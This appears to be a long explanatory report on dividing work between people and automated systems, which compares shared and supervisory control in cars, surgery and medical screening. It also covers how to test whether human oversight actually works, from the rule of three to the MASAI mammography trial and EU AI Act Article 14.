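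A priority queue lets the 21 helpers answer urgent requests first, but it doesn't add capacity. If 5% of the requests are urgent, about 17 arrive in the first minute, which the helpers can easily handle. But the software may not detect that its car is blocking an ambulance, in which case the request goes to the back of the queue. The ambulance crew therefore need another way to reach the company, with staff who do nothing else during an emergency. Waymo has told the city that it now ranks problems by urgency, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026).

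The company can also reduce demand by taking cars off the road. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged, when many cars were already stuck. Suspending it sooner would have cost the company fares and left people looking for another way home in a blackout. Cars returning to the depot would still have had to cross dark junctions, so the company would have needed to park some of them nearby.

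### The rules since 2026

California updated its driverless vehicle regulations on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. Companies must now answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can electronically order cars out of an area, and Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote staff. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that companies must report immobilised vehicles.

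The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the phone. But it applies to calls from people, so a company could meet it while hundreds of its cars waited for a helper. The two-minute rule may be hard to follow in an emergency, because a car can't leave an area if other stopped cars are in front of it.

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Senator Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate and is working on a bill. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that after the July stoppage, the mayor asked the state for standards that cover extraordinary events as well as normal traffic.

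The city's transport agency had already asked for emergency plans that become more demanding as a fleet grows. A fixed ratio of helpers to cars would not be enough, as the invented fleet shows. If the company doubled both, to 4,000 cars and 42 helpers, a citywide power cut would leave about 3,500 cars standing in the streets instead of 1,750.

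## Choosing between sharing and supervising

Forty-two helpers can't share the steering of 4,000 cars, so a driverless fleet has to rely on supervision. When each car has its own driver, designers can choose between sharing and supervising. Joost de Winter and David Abbink debated that choice in front of their students for ten years, and a 2022 paper by de Winter and colleagues presents the debate. Abbink argues for shared control and de Winter for traded control, while their co-author Petermeijer tries to reconcile the two positions. Under traded control, the driver supervises the computer whenever it is steering, so most of the arguments also apply to supervisory control.

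### The case for keeping the driver involved

Advocates of shared control and advocates of supervisory control both accept that automation has six pitfalls. People lose track of the situation or of what the automation is doing, they lose skill, and their workload swings between too little and too much. They may also take more risks, trust the automation too much, or refuse to use it.

Abbink blames these problems on trading control, not on automation itself. The same steering program can turn the wheel alone or push on it gently while the driver steers, so the designer decides whether the driver stays involved. Airlines have made trading work, but their pilots are trained professionals who fly in pairs, follow checklists and usually have more time than an ordinary driver, who may have only a few seconds and nobody to help.

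A driver who shares the steering can feel what the computer is about to do and correct it without switching it off. She can also use fast reflexes, as people do when they stumble. Abbink would accept trading control once carmakers take responsibility for crashes that happen while the automation is driving. Until then, he thinks a driver who would be blamed for a crash should keep her hands on the wheel.

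Petermeijer points out that there is little evidence for one step in this argument, that keeping drivers physically involved through forces on the wheel also keeps them attentive. After months of use, their minds may still wander. The Delft experiment with strong guidance gives some reason to worry, since some drivers almost let go of the wheel.

### The case for letting the computer drive

De Winter replies that sharing produces small improvements in tasks that computers already do better than people, such as staying in the middle of a lane. Sharing also makes the driver and computer work against each other when their decisions differ, for instance about overtaking, and when their decisions match, the driver can be unsure whether the system is on. Carmakers therefore add status lights and hands-on-wheel warnings to lane-keeping systems, which makes the communication less natural than Abbink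 suggests.

De Winter's main objection is that a person kept in the loop still makes errors. Sheridan, who helped invent supervisory control, raised similar doubts in *Human Centered Automation: Oxymoron or Common Sense?* (1995). People can be slow and unreliable, so operators of nuclear plants and high-speed trains must keep their hands off the controls in some critical situations. De Winter adds that a complete sensor failure just before a bend is rare, and that designers should weigh such failures against the crashes that automation prevents.

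He also argues that human error causes most road deaths. Petermeijer calls this a fallacy, because the law makes drivers responsible for controlling the car, so they get the blame for almost any crash in which the car worked as designed. Like Rasmussen's collection of nuclear accidents, crash statistics leave out the accidents that people prevented.

Abbink and de Winter disagree about whether emergency braking belongs in the debate. Abbink excludes it because it acts when no driver could, and because nobody drives carelessly expecting it to step in. De Winter accuses him of removing an inconvenient counterexample. Abbink has the stronger argument about definitions, since shared control requires a task that either party could do. But de Winter is right to include emergency braking, because a designer has to decide who acts in the last second before a crash, whatever the arrangement is called.

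### What drivers did when the automation failed

Abbink's best-known evidence comes from Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*. Ten people used a stick to steer a simulated car along a winding road with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. At the end of the last run, the automation failed in a bend. Five drivers had been sharing control with a computer that did most of the driving, and all five stayed on the road, though some strayed briefly into the opposite lane. The other five had been letting the computer drive, and all five left the road.

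If the arrangement made no difference and five of the ten drivers were going to leave the road anyway, all five would be in the same group by chance about once in 126 times, so the result is stronger than the small sample might suggest. But the supervising drivers were allowed to take their hands off the stick, which makes it hard to separate the effect of sharing control from the effect of holding the stick. The 2022 debate describes the failure as silent, whereas Flemisch and colleagues report that a warning sounded, which makes the supervising drivers' failure worse evidence for supervision. The researchers called their data preliminary and advised caution.

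In *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams*, Koerten, Abbink and Zgonnikov (2022) tested shared control of the gas pedal instead of the steering. Their 24 drivers took turns in a simulated ring of 21 cars, where small changes of speed can build into a traffic jam. Each person drove in three conditions: manually, with a pedal that became stiffer or lighter to guide them, and with fully automated speed.

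While it worked, the automation performed best, clearing the jam for all 24 drivers. The guiding pedal cleared it for 22 drivers and manual driving for 15. The automation also let more cars through, while the guiding pedal let through no more than manual driving did.

The researchers then made the program register the car in front as a kilometre away. Five of the 24 drivers crashed under full automation and none with the guiding pedal. The difference in crashes narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), but drivers with the guiding pedal clearly stayed farther behind the car in front. Attention may not be the whole explanation, because a computer with less control does less damage when it is wrong, even if the driver is no more alert. Under automation, the fault made the car accelerate by itself, whereas with guidance it only made the pedal easier to press.

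*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that made trading control as easy as possible. In it, 24 drivers overtook slower traffic on a simulated country road. In one arrangement, they shared the steering with the computer. In the other, even a light push on the wheel gave them full control, and the computer gradually took it back after they had stopped pushing for a second. On every automated run, the computer steered towards a motorcyclist without warning.

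Drivers reacted faster when they shared control than when they supervised, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also stayed further from a collision and needed less force. But George and colleagues detected reactions slightly differently in the two arrangements, which may account for part of the difference. A failure happened on every run, so drivers had little chance to become complacent, and the experiment probably overstates how well both arrangements work. Slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of control, so a designer shouldn't rely on asking drivers whether they feel in control.

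These comparisons took place in simulators, but Petermeijer and colleagues compared sharing and trading in a real car on a test track, using the same steering program for both. The program took the car uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Drivers switched the automation off by taking over when trading control, whereas when sharing it they corrected the path while the wheel pushed back. They preferred sharing, according to the summary in the 2022 debate, which gives no figures and lists the study as a manuscript in preparation.

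*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) tested human failures as well as computer failures. Eleven drivers each met ten obstacles per simulated run, two of them invisible to the driver and two others invisible to the computer. When the computer missed an obstacle, drivers did worst if they had to press a button to take over. When the driver couldn't see the obstacle, results were worst if the computer stepped in only when it expected a crash. Haptic sharing gave the best overall result, although sharing control sometimes led to collisions with obstacles that both the driver and the computer could see. However, because four in ten obstacles were hidden from one or the other, the experiment favoured the arrangement that coped best with failure. On a real road, the best arrangement depends on how often the driver and the computer each fail.

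### One second to steer

*The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) provides the numbers for such a calculation. In a simulator, a pedestrian, deer or vehicle entered the road about one second ahead of a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, and the computer steered around it. For 16 of the 48 drivers, the computer disconnected the steering wheel from the car during the manoeuvre. The other drivers shared control with the computer, 16 with weak guidance and 16 with strong guidance that was about three times as stiff.

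Each driver met eight obstacles that the computer handled as intended, and then the computer failed once. For half of each group, it did not respond to an obstacle, and for the other half, it steered into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle.

| Collisions | Wheel disconnected | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer works as intended | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
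| Computer does nothing | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Computer steers into traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

With weak guidance, drivers hit 23% of the obstacles when the computer helped and 25% when it did nothing. The 25% figure comes from only eight drivers, but the similar rates suggest that weak guidance was of little use in an emergency. When the computer did nothing, all three groups were steering by hand. The drivers who were used to a disconnected wheel did worst, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Some of these drivers said they had relied on the computer to avoid the obstacle.

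### Redoing the calculation

De Winter uses these results to estimate collisions per 1,000 emergencies. If f is the computer's failure rate, a the chance of a collision when it works and b the chance when it fails, the number is

1,000 × [(1 − f)a + fb]

He assumes that the computer steers into traffic in 1% of emergencies. For strong guidance, this gives 1,000 × (0.99 × 6/128 + 0.01 × 7/8) = 55 collisions, compared with 10 for the disconnected wheel and 228 for weak guidance. He adds that the automation would cause the fewest crashes even if it were only 75% reliable.

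| Failure rate and type | Wheel disconnected | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, steers into traffic | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 10%, steers into traffic | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 25%, steers into traffic | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 30%, steers into traffic | 300 | 295 | 271 |
| 1%, does nothing | 8 | 51 | 227 |
| 10%, does nothing | 75 | 92 | 229 |
| 25%, does nothing | 188 | 160 | 232 |

The claim about 75% reliability is correct for the failure he chose, but by only four collisions in 1,000. If one more of the eight drivers with strong guidance had avoided the oncoming traffic, that arrangement would have had 223 collisions instead of 254 and ranked first. If the computer fails by doing nothing, strong guidance is better at 75% reliability and stays better until the failure rate falls to about 16%. At a 1% failure rate, however, the disconnected wheel is much better whichever way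 the computer fails.

A more serious problem is that the calculation treats false swerves as a share of emergencies. The computer steered into traffic when there was no obstacle, so it could make the same mistake during ordinary driving, where a car spends far more time. At the same collision rates, disconnecting the wheel stops being safer once there are about 360 false swerves for every 1,000 real emergencies. If a driver meets one such emergency every 100,000 kilometres, that limit is about one false swerve every 275,000 kilometres. A manufacturer would have to demonstrate that the computer stays below this limit, and a test of how well the car avoids obstacles would not show this.

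The experiment therefore supports de Winter's view of emergencies that leave about a second to respond, provided false alarms are rare. It provides little evidence about a motorway journey, because the drivers with the disconnected wheel couldn't take over during the manoeuvre. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest making the guidance stiffer as the computer's confidence increases, which Owan and colleagues did with their robot's handle.

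### A settlement based on complexity

Petermeijer thinks his colleagues disagree because they have different roads in mind. De Winter is thinking of places where automation works, or soon will, and Abbink of places where it often needs correcting. Petermeijer proposes trading control in simple, structured surroundings, where the car can warn the driver early, and sharing control in moderately complex ones, where its limits are harder to define. He proposes that the driver steer alone in the most complex places, such as crowded city centres.

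Mercedes-Benz's motorway traffic system is at the simple end. When the debate was published, the system worked only on certain stretches of motorway, at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and gave the driver ten seconds' notice to take over. Emergency braking belongs there too, because the decision is so simple.

The paper illustrates the choice between sharing and supervising with three curves of performance against complexity, which it calls hypothetical and which no experiment has measured. "Complexity" also combines several things that can vary separately. An empty road in thick fog has little traffic but may blind the sensors, while a busy junction may be well within the computer's abilities. If the driver has to take over as the surroundings become more complex, the handover will come when it is hardest, a problem the paper acknowledges. It is more useful to ask separately about the time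 available, the computer's limits and whether the vehicle can stop safely.

### Safety records since the debate

Abbink argued in 2022 that cars would go on needing drivers, at least outside limited areas. Since then, Waymo's driverless taxis have covered many millions of miles in busy cities, where only humans would drive according to Petermeijer's curves. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the first 56.7 million of these miles with human driving in the same areas, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Serious crashes are so rare that the true reduction in them could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 99%.

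The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million miles, published in late 2024, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Claims data avoids relying on police reports, which often miss small crashes, but the study still isn't independent of Waymo.

Records for cars that a driver supervises are harder to interpret. Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles its cars drove with Autopilot technology in use in the third quarter of 2025, and one for every 993,000 miles without it. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile, and the driver may have prevented some crashes by taking over. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights, while the company's supervised driving software was in use.

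In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, published a comparison of crashes and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars. The comparison didn't rely on a carmaker's own count, and it found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes.

Waymo's record supports de Winter's belief that automation can outperform drivers, but it isn't evidence for trading control, because nobody in the car takes over. Waymo removed the need for an emergency takeover by building a car that can stop on its own. Crash rates also leave out the harm a stopped car can cause, such as the 40-minute delay to an ambulance in San Francisco. None of these records includes a fleet in which drivers and computers continuously shared the steering, so they can't be used to compare sharing with supervision.

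### Does complex work call for collaboration?

Driving usually involves one person and one computer. In *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, Naikar and colleagues (2023) consider wildfires, pandemics and military operations, in which many teams use many machines. They argue that people in such settings will need to collaborate more with AI and supervise it less.

Unpredictable events disrupt plans as well as procedures. An AI system trained on past examples may also fail when conditions no longer resemble them. People and machines will then have different information about the situation, so they need to solve problems together, because a person who waits for the machine to fail will contribute her knowledge too late.

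Field studies of human teams support the idea. In emergency services and on warships, people notice when a colleague is struggling and step into that person's role, sometimes without formal training for it. Naikar and colleagues want people and machines to divide work with similar flexibility, doing some tasks together and passing others back and forth as circumstances change. Their "collaboration" therefore includes trading as well as sharing, and is closer to Johnson and colleagues' coactive design than to a steering wheel that pushes back against the driver.

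The argument is a good explanation of why a fixed division of work will eventually fail. But the supporting studies were mostly of people working with people, who can explain what they are doing and usually know when a task is beyond their ability, and a machine may do neither. Collaboration also takes time, which the operators of Spain's grid did not have in the final minute before the 2025 blackout.

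### What people add to AI, and what they take away

Sheridan's doubts apply here too, because a collaborator can make a good answer worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), combines 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

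Two of the experiments show that people and an AI working together can do worse than the AI alone or better than either. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they managed only 69%. In another, people classified images of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%.

If people's mistakes had been independent of the AI's, and people had always known which answer to trust, the combined scores would have been 1 − 0.45 × 0.27 = 88% for the reviews and 1 − 0.19 × 0.27 = 95% for the birds. People came close to the maximum with birds because they knew enough to recognise many of the AI's mistakes. With the reviews, they often overruled the AI when it was right. Across the experiments, too, combinations tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI alone, and to lose when the AI was better.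 Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no clear difference.

This is evidence against any general claim that collaboration gives the best result. It is weaker evidence against Naikar and colleagues' argument about complex settings, because in most of the experiments one person received advice on a stable, well-defined decision. The experiments rarely tested what happens when conditions change and the AI's training no longer fits, which is when a person would be most useful. They also tested very few arrangements in which the person and the AI each had their own part of the task.

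Later medical experiments suggest that how people and AI work together matters. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases and gave half of them access to GPT-4. Access made little difference: doctors with it scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access.

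In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with a version of the model designed for collaboration. The clinician and the model each made a diagnosis, and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the model's opinion came before their own and 82% when it came after, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. Neither score differed significantly from the model's score alone. Better collaboration closed most of the gap, but the study didn't show that clinicians added anything on written cases. With real patients, clinicians would also have to notice what a written case leaves out.

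### Six questions for deciding

The questions below build on Petermeijer's settlement and on a rule from Abbink and colleagues, who prefer trading control when the person has enough time to get back into the task and the computer can reliably detect when she is needed. The questions apply to one task on one layer, and most of the answers are in the profile form.

| Question | Favours sharing | Favours supervising |
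|---|---|---|
| Is the time margin longer than a slow user's takeover time? | No, but someone already at the controls could act in time | Yes, with time to spare |
| Are the operating limits known? | No, or they shift during the task | Yes, and the computer detects them early |
| How fast is the task? | A person can follow it and correct it without much delay | It is too fast to follow, delayed, or so slow that constant involvement wastes hours |
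| How many processes does one person handle? | One | Several |
| What does an error cost? | Serious harm that the person is good at preventing | Little or reversible harm, or the person's own errors are the greater danger |
| Is there a safe stop? | No, so somebody has to keep the task going | Yes, and the computer can reach it alone |

One row can rule out an arrangement, so the choice shouldn't go to whichever arrangement gets the most answers. A person with 20 machines can't share control of all of them, whatever the answers in the other rows. If the time margin is too short even for someone with her hands on the controls, neither arrangement will protect her, and the computer has to act alone or the organisation has to slow the task down. If the limits are unknown and there is no safe stop, and one person also has many processes, the organisation should automate less or hire more people.

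### A motorway cruise and a surgical stitch

Suppose a car is travelling at 120 kilometres an hour on a mapped motorway, and a surgeon is using a robot to sew two ends of a bowel together. The figures below are illustrative.

| Question | Motorway cruise | Stitching the bowel |
|---|---|---|
| Time margin | 60 seconds before a mapped exit, but 4.5 seconds before debris 150 metres ahead | About 3 seconds if the needle drifts, but a fraction of a second if the thread starts to tear the tissue |
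| Operating limits | Mostly known, apart from debris and sudden weather | Hard to define, because tissue moves, bleeds and varies between patients |
| Speed | Fast but repetitive | Slow enough for a surgeon to guide |
| Processes | One | One |
| Cost of error | Possibly fatal, and drivers get tired and distracted | Possibly fatal if the join leaks, though the surgeon can replace a bad stitch that she notices |
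| Safe stop | Yes, if the car can reach the hard shoulder or brake safely in its lane | Partly, because moving tissue can tear on a needle that has stopped halfway through |

On the motorway, the choice depends more on whether the car can handle rare events without the driver than on how well it cruises. Supervision is reasonable for the mapped exit, because sixty seconds is enough for most drivers to take the wheel and settle their steering, even if they need the 35 to 40 seconds that Merat and colleagues measured. But 4.5 seconds is too short for a driver who has been reading to respond to the debris. The car has to detect it and brake by itself, which at this speed takes about 70 metres on a dry road with hard braking. If the manufacturer can't show that the car does this reliably, the driver should share the steering and keep watching the road.

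For the stitch, shared control is the better starting point. The surgeon guides the needle while the robot steadies her hand and resists movement towards a blood vessel. If the needle drifts, she can correct it within three seconds because she is already holding the controls. A supervisor would first have to notice the drift and take over, and her controls might not match the position of the instrument. Neither arrangement protects against the tearing thread, since even a surgeon who reacts immediately needs about half a second to move. The robot should therefore limit the pulling force automatically, and the surgeon should be able to change the limit.

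The choice between sharing and supervising may change as engineers learn more about the robot's limits. In *Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis*, Hamed Saeidi and colleagues (2022) had a supervised robot sew bowel in living pigs. The robot proposed where to place the stitches, a person chose a plan, and the robot carried it out while a camera tracked the tissue. If the tissue moved too far, the robot suggested a new plan. Pausing the robot before it reaches its limits gives the supervisor time, but this works only for changes the camera can detect. A surgeon who spots bleeding the camera has missed still needs to be able to stop the needle and finish the stitch by hand.

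## Testing the arrangement and showing that oversight works

A surgeon who supervises a stitching robot is supposed to stop the needle if she sees bleeding that the camera has missed. Only testing can show how often she would do so in time, and most tests don't cover such moments. Abbink and colleagues admitted to self-confirming tests, which usually compared shared control with manual control on the tasks the computer was designed for. A computer that works throughout the test will usually help, so the comparison shows little about what happens when it stops working.

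### Testing beyond the operating limits

Abbink and colleagues turned this criticism into their third axiom, which says that researchers should test a person and a machine both inside and outside the conditions the machine was built for, wherever people might realistically use it. For lane-keeping assistance, that includes roadworks with yellow lines painted over the old white ones, as well as ordinary motorway driving, so that failures don't dominate the result.

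A test should compare an arrangement with the alternative actually being considered. A carmaker choosing between shared and supervisory control should compare those two, rather than either one with manual driving. Both test groups also need the same steering program, sensors and fault. Otherwise, better software in one group could be mistaken for a better division of work.

Abbink and colleagues describe one early study that did compare sharing control with trading it, on busy expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. Drivers preferred a gas pedal that used force to guide them over adaptive cruise control, mainly because they were annoyed at having to keep switching the cruise control off and on in slow traffic. A cruise control that worked at any speed would have removed that annoyance, so the result is stronger evidence about that product than about trading control.

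Abbink and colleagues warn that surgeons and laypeople can produce different results with the same robot, so the choice of test participants also matters. They also want researchers to prioritize patient outcomes over how precisely the instrument moved.

### One surprise per person

In a test, the computer's failure has to surprise the participant, as Casner's experiment with airline pilots showed. After the first failure, participants know that the computer can fail, so each person provides only one measurement of how people react to an unexpected failure. Averaging that measurement with later ones hides the reaction.

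To test the roadworks problem, researchers could have one group of drivers share the steering with the computer and another group supervise it. Both groups spend 40 uneventful minutes on a simulated motorway. The program then follows the old white lines towards a row of cones, and gives no warning because it has not detected the camera's error in reading the lines. The researchers record whether each driver avoids the cones and how much time was left when the driver turned the wheel. They can repeat the failure to see how fast people learn, as long as they report those runs separately.

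A driver may avoid hitting the cones by luck, so the researchers also need to find out what she knew. Mica Endsley developed a method in which researchers freeze the simulator, blank the screens and ask the driver questions, such as whether there is a car in the next lane, which lines the computer is following and what it will do at the cones. Asking before the failure would alert the driver, so it is better to ask a separate group of drivers, freezing the simulator at the moment when the failure would have begun.

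Suppose 30% of the supervising drivers would hit the cones, compared with 10% of those sharing control. The researchers would need about 62 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Several of the driving experiments in the debate over shared control had 24 or fewer drivers in total.

### Why a clean record proves so little

Showing that one arrangement is safe takes far more people than showing that it is better than another. Suppose a takeover fails with probability p. The chance that n independent takeovers all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting

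(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is known as the rule of three. The table uses the exact formula, which gives somewhat lower figures than 3/n when there are few trials.

| Surprise trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

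All five drivers who shared control in Flemisch and colleagues' experiment stayed on the road when the automation failed, but with so few drivers, the true rate of leaving the road could still be as high as 45%. None of Koerten and colleagues' 24 drivers crashed with the guiding pedal, but the true crash rate could still be as high as 12%.

To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 takeovers fail, a company needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Each trial needs a different person, because the company can surprise each person only once. At an hour per trial, one simulator running 40 hours a week would take 75 weeks. If one takeover fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700 trials. The trials would cover only the kind of failure tested, so 3,000 successful takeovers at roadworks would not show that people can take over safely in fog.

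### When nobody can run 3,000 trials

Relying less on the driver reduces the number of driver trials needed. Suppose the company wants no more than 1 in 1,000 faults to cause a crash, and it adds an emergency brake that works separately from the steering program. Engineers can test the brake thousands of times without surprising anyone. If they show that it fails in at most 1 in 100 faults, the driver can fail in 1 in 10, and about 30 clean trials are enough to support that. Multiplying these failure rates is valid only if the brake and the driver fail independently, but fog can keep both from detecting an obstacle.

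The company can also learn more from each trial by measuring how much time drivers had left, not just whether they succeeded. It is more reassuring if most drivers act with six seconds to spare than with half a second. But estimating a 1-in-1,000 event from a few dozen measurements requires an assumption about the slowest drivers. Takeover times have a long tail, so assuming they follow a bell curve would make the system look safer than it is.

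Some workplaces can test people during normal work. Airport scanners add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and the software records whether the screener notices. This produces thousands of trials with working screeners. However, the screeners know that test images will appear, which probably keeps them more alert than an operator who hasn't seen a fault in two years. It would be unsafe to test drivers this way by steering their cars at cones during ordinary trips.

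If none of these methods is enough, the company can start where failures can be reversed and expand only as evidence accumulates. It can also choose an arrangement that doesn't depend on a quick human response. It should not treat a dozen successful demonstrations as proof that people will catch the rare failure.

### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

Very few divisions of work between people and computers have been tested in a large randomised trial. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested one. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram one after the other, or to a reading supported by software.

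The software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a later study of the same software. The software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software decided which examinations a second radiologist would read, but a person still made the decision about every woman.

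Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screenings, and they include cancers that the screening missed. Some of the counts below come from the trial's earlier report on detection and workload.

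| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no increase in false alarms. About 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

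Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers designed the trial to check that AI support was not much worse, and it passed that test, but it did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Such questions take a lot of data to answer. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in an early safety analysis of 80,033 women, even the difference in cancers found at screening narrowly missed statistical significance.

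The share of cancers found at screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, instead of 82, its share would still have been 338/431, or 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer appearing afterwards. Some of these additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up is needed to show whether fewer women die.

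The trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so it can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the decision support. It had no group in which the software worked alone, and none in which two radiologists both used it. The arrangement worked well with software that mostly worked. The researchers didn't make the software fail on purpose, so the trial doesn't show how many errors a radiologist would catch if a new scanner made the scores unreliable.

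They also apply to one version of the software, 1.7. When researchers ran old mammograms through versions 1.7 and 2.1, version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and version 2.1 gave that score to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, the share of these cancers that only one radiologist would see falls from 12.9% to 6.5%. This update was an improvement, but it changed the division of work without anyone changing the rule, and another update could make the division worse. Both versions gave a score of 10 to only about 45% of interval cancers, so the update made almost no difference for those.

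### Colonoscopy after doctors got used to AI

A trial that measures only doctors' performance with AI can't show what happens to their ability to work without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied whether that ability changed in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

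The researchers compared only the colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

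*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that using AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. The study is a reason for concern, but not strong proof. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for those months, so anything else that changed could explain the drop. For example, the doctors may have been more rushed, since the centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI.

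With the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than before it arrived. Randomised trials have generally found that such software helps, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may still have had the skill but looked less carefully because they had got used to the software pointing things out. The result for patients would be the same, but the hospital would need a different remedy, since a reminder or a regular day without AI might restore attention, whereas lost skill needs retraining.

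A better study would randomly assign centres to get the software early or late and test all the doctors without it at regular intervals. A hospital can run a similar test by setting aside random days without AI, which would also give the doctors the practice that Bainbridge recommended. To have a good chance of detecting a 6-point drop, it would need about 820 examinations without AI in each period. That is feasible for a group of hospitals, but no single doctor does enough examinations to show reliably whether her own performance has dropped.

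### What Article 14 requires

Evidence that oversight works may soon matter legally. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. These systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The maker can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

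*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor can go through a checklist, which is cheap but may show only that the right documents and buttons exist. Researchers can also observe whether overseers catch errors, which is slow, expensive and hard to transfer from one workplace to another. The table lists what Article 14 requires overseers to be able to do, with an example of each kind of evidence. Some checklist items follow Langer and colleagues, and the tests are illustrations.

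| The overseer must be able to | A checklist might ask | A test might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Has she had training? | Can she predict which unfamiliar cases it will get wrong? |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Has someone told her about this tendency? | How many planted errors does she accept? |
| Interpret its output correctly | Does the manual explain the score? | Can she say how likely cancer is at a score of 9? |
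| Disregard or reverse its output | Does she have permission? | Does she reverse wrong outputs and leave correct ones alone? |
| Interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state | Is there a stop button? | Does she press it within the time margin? |

For most remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

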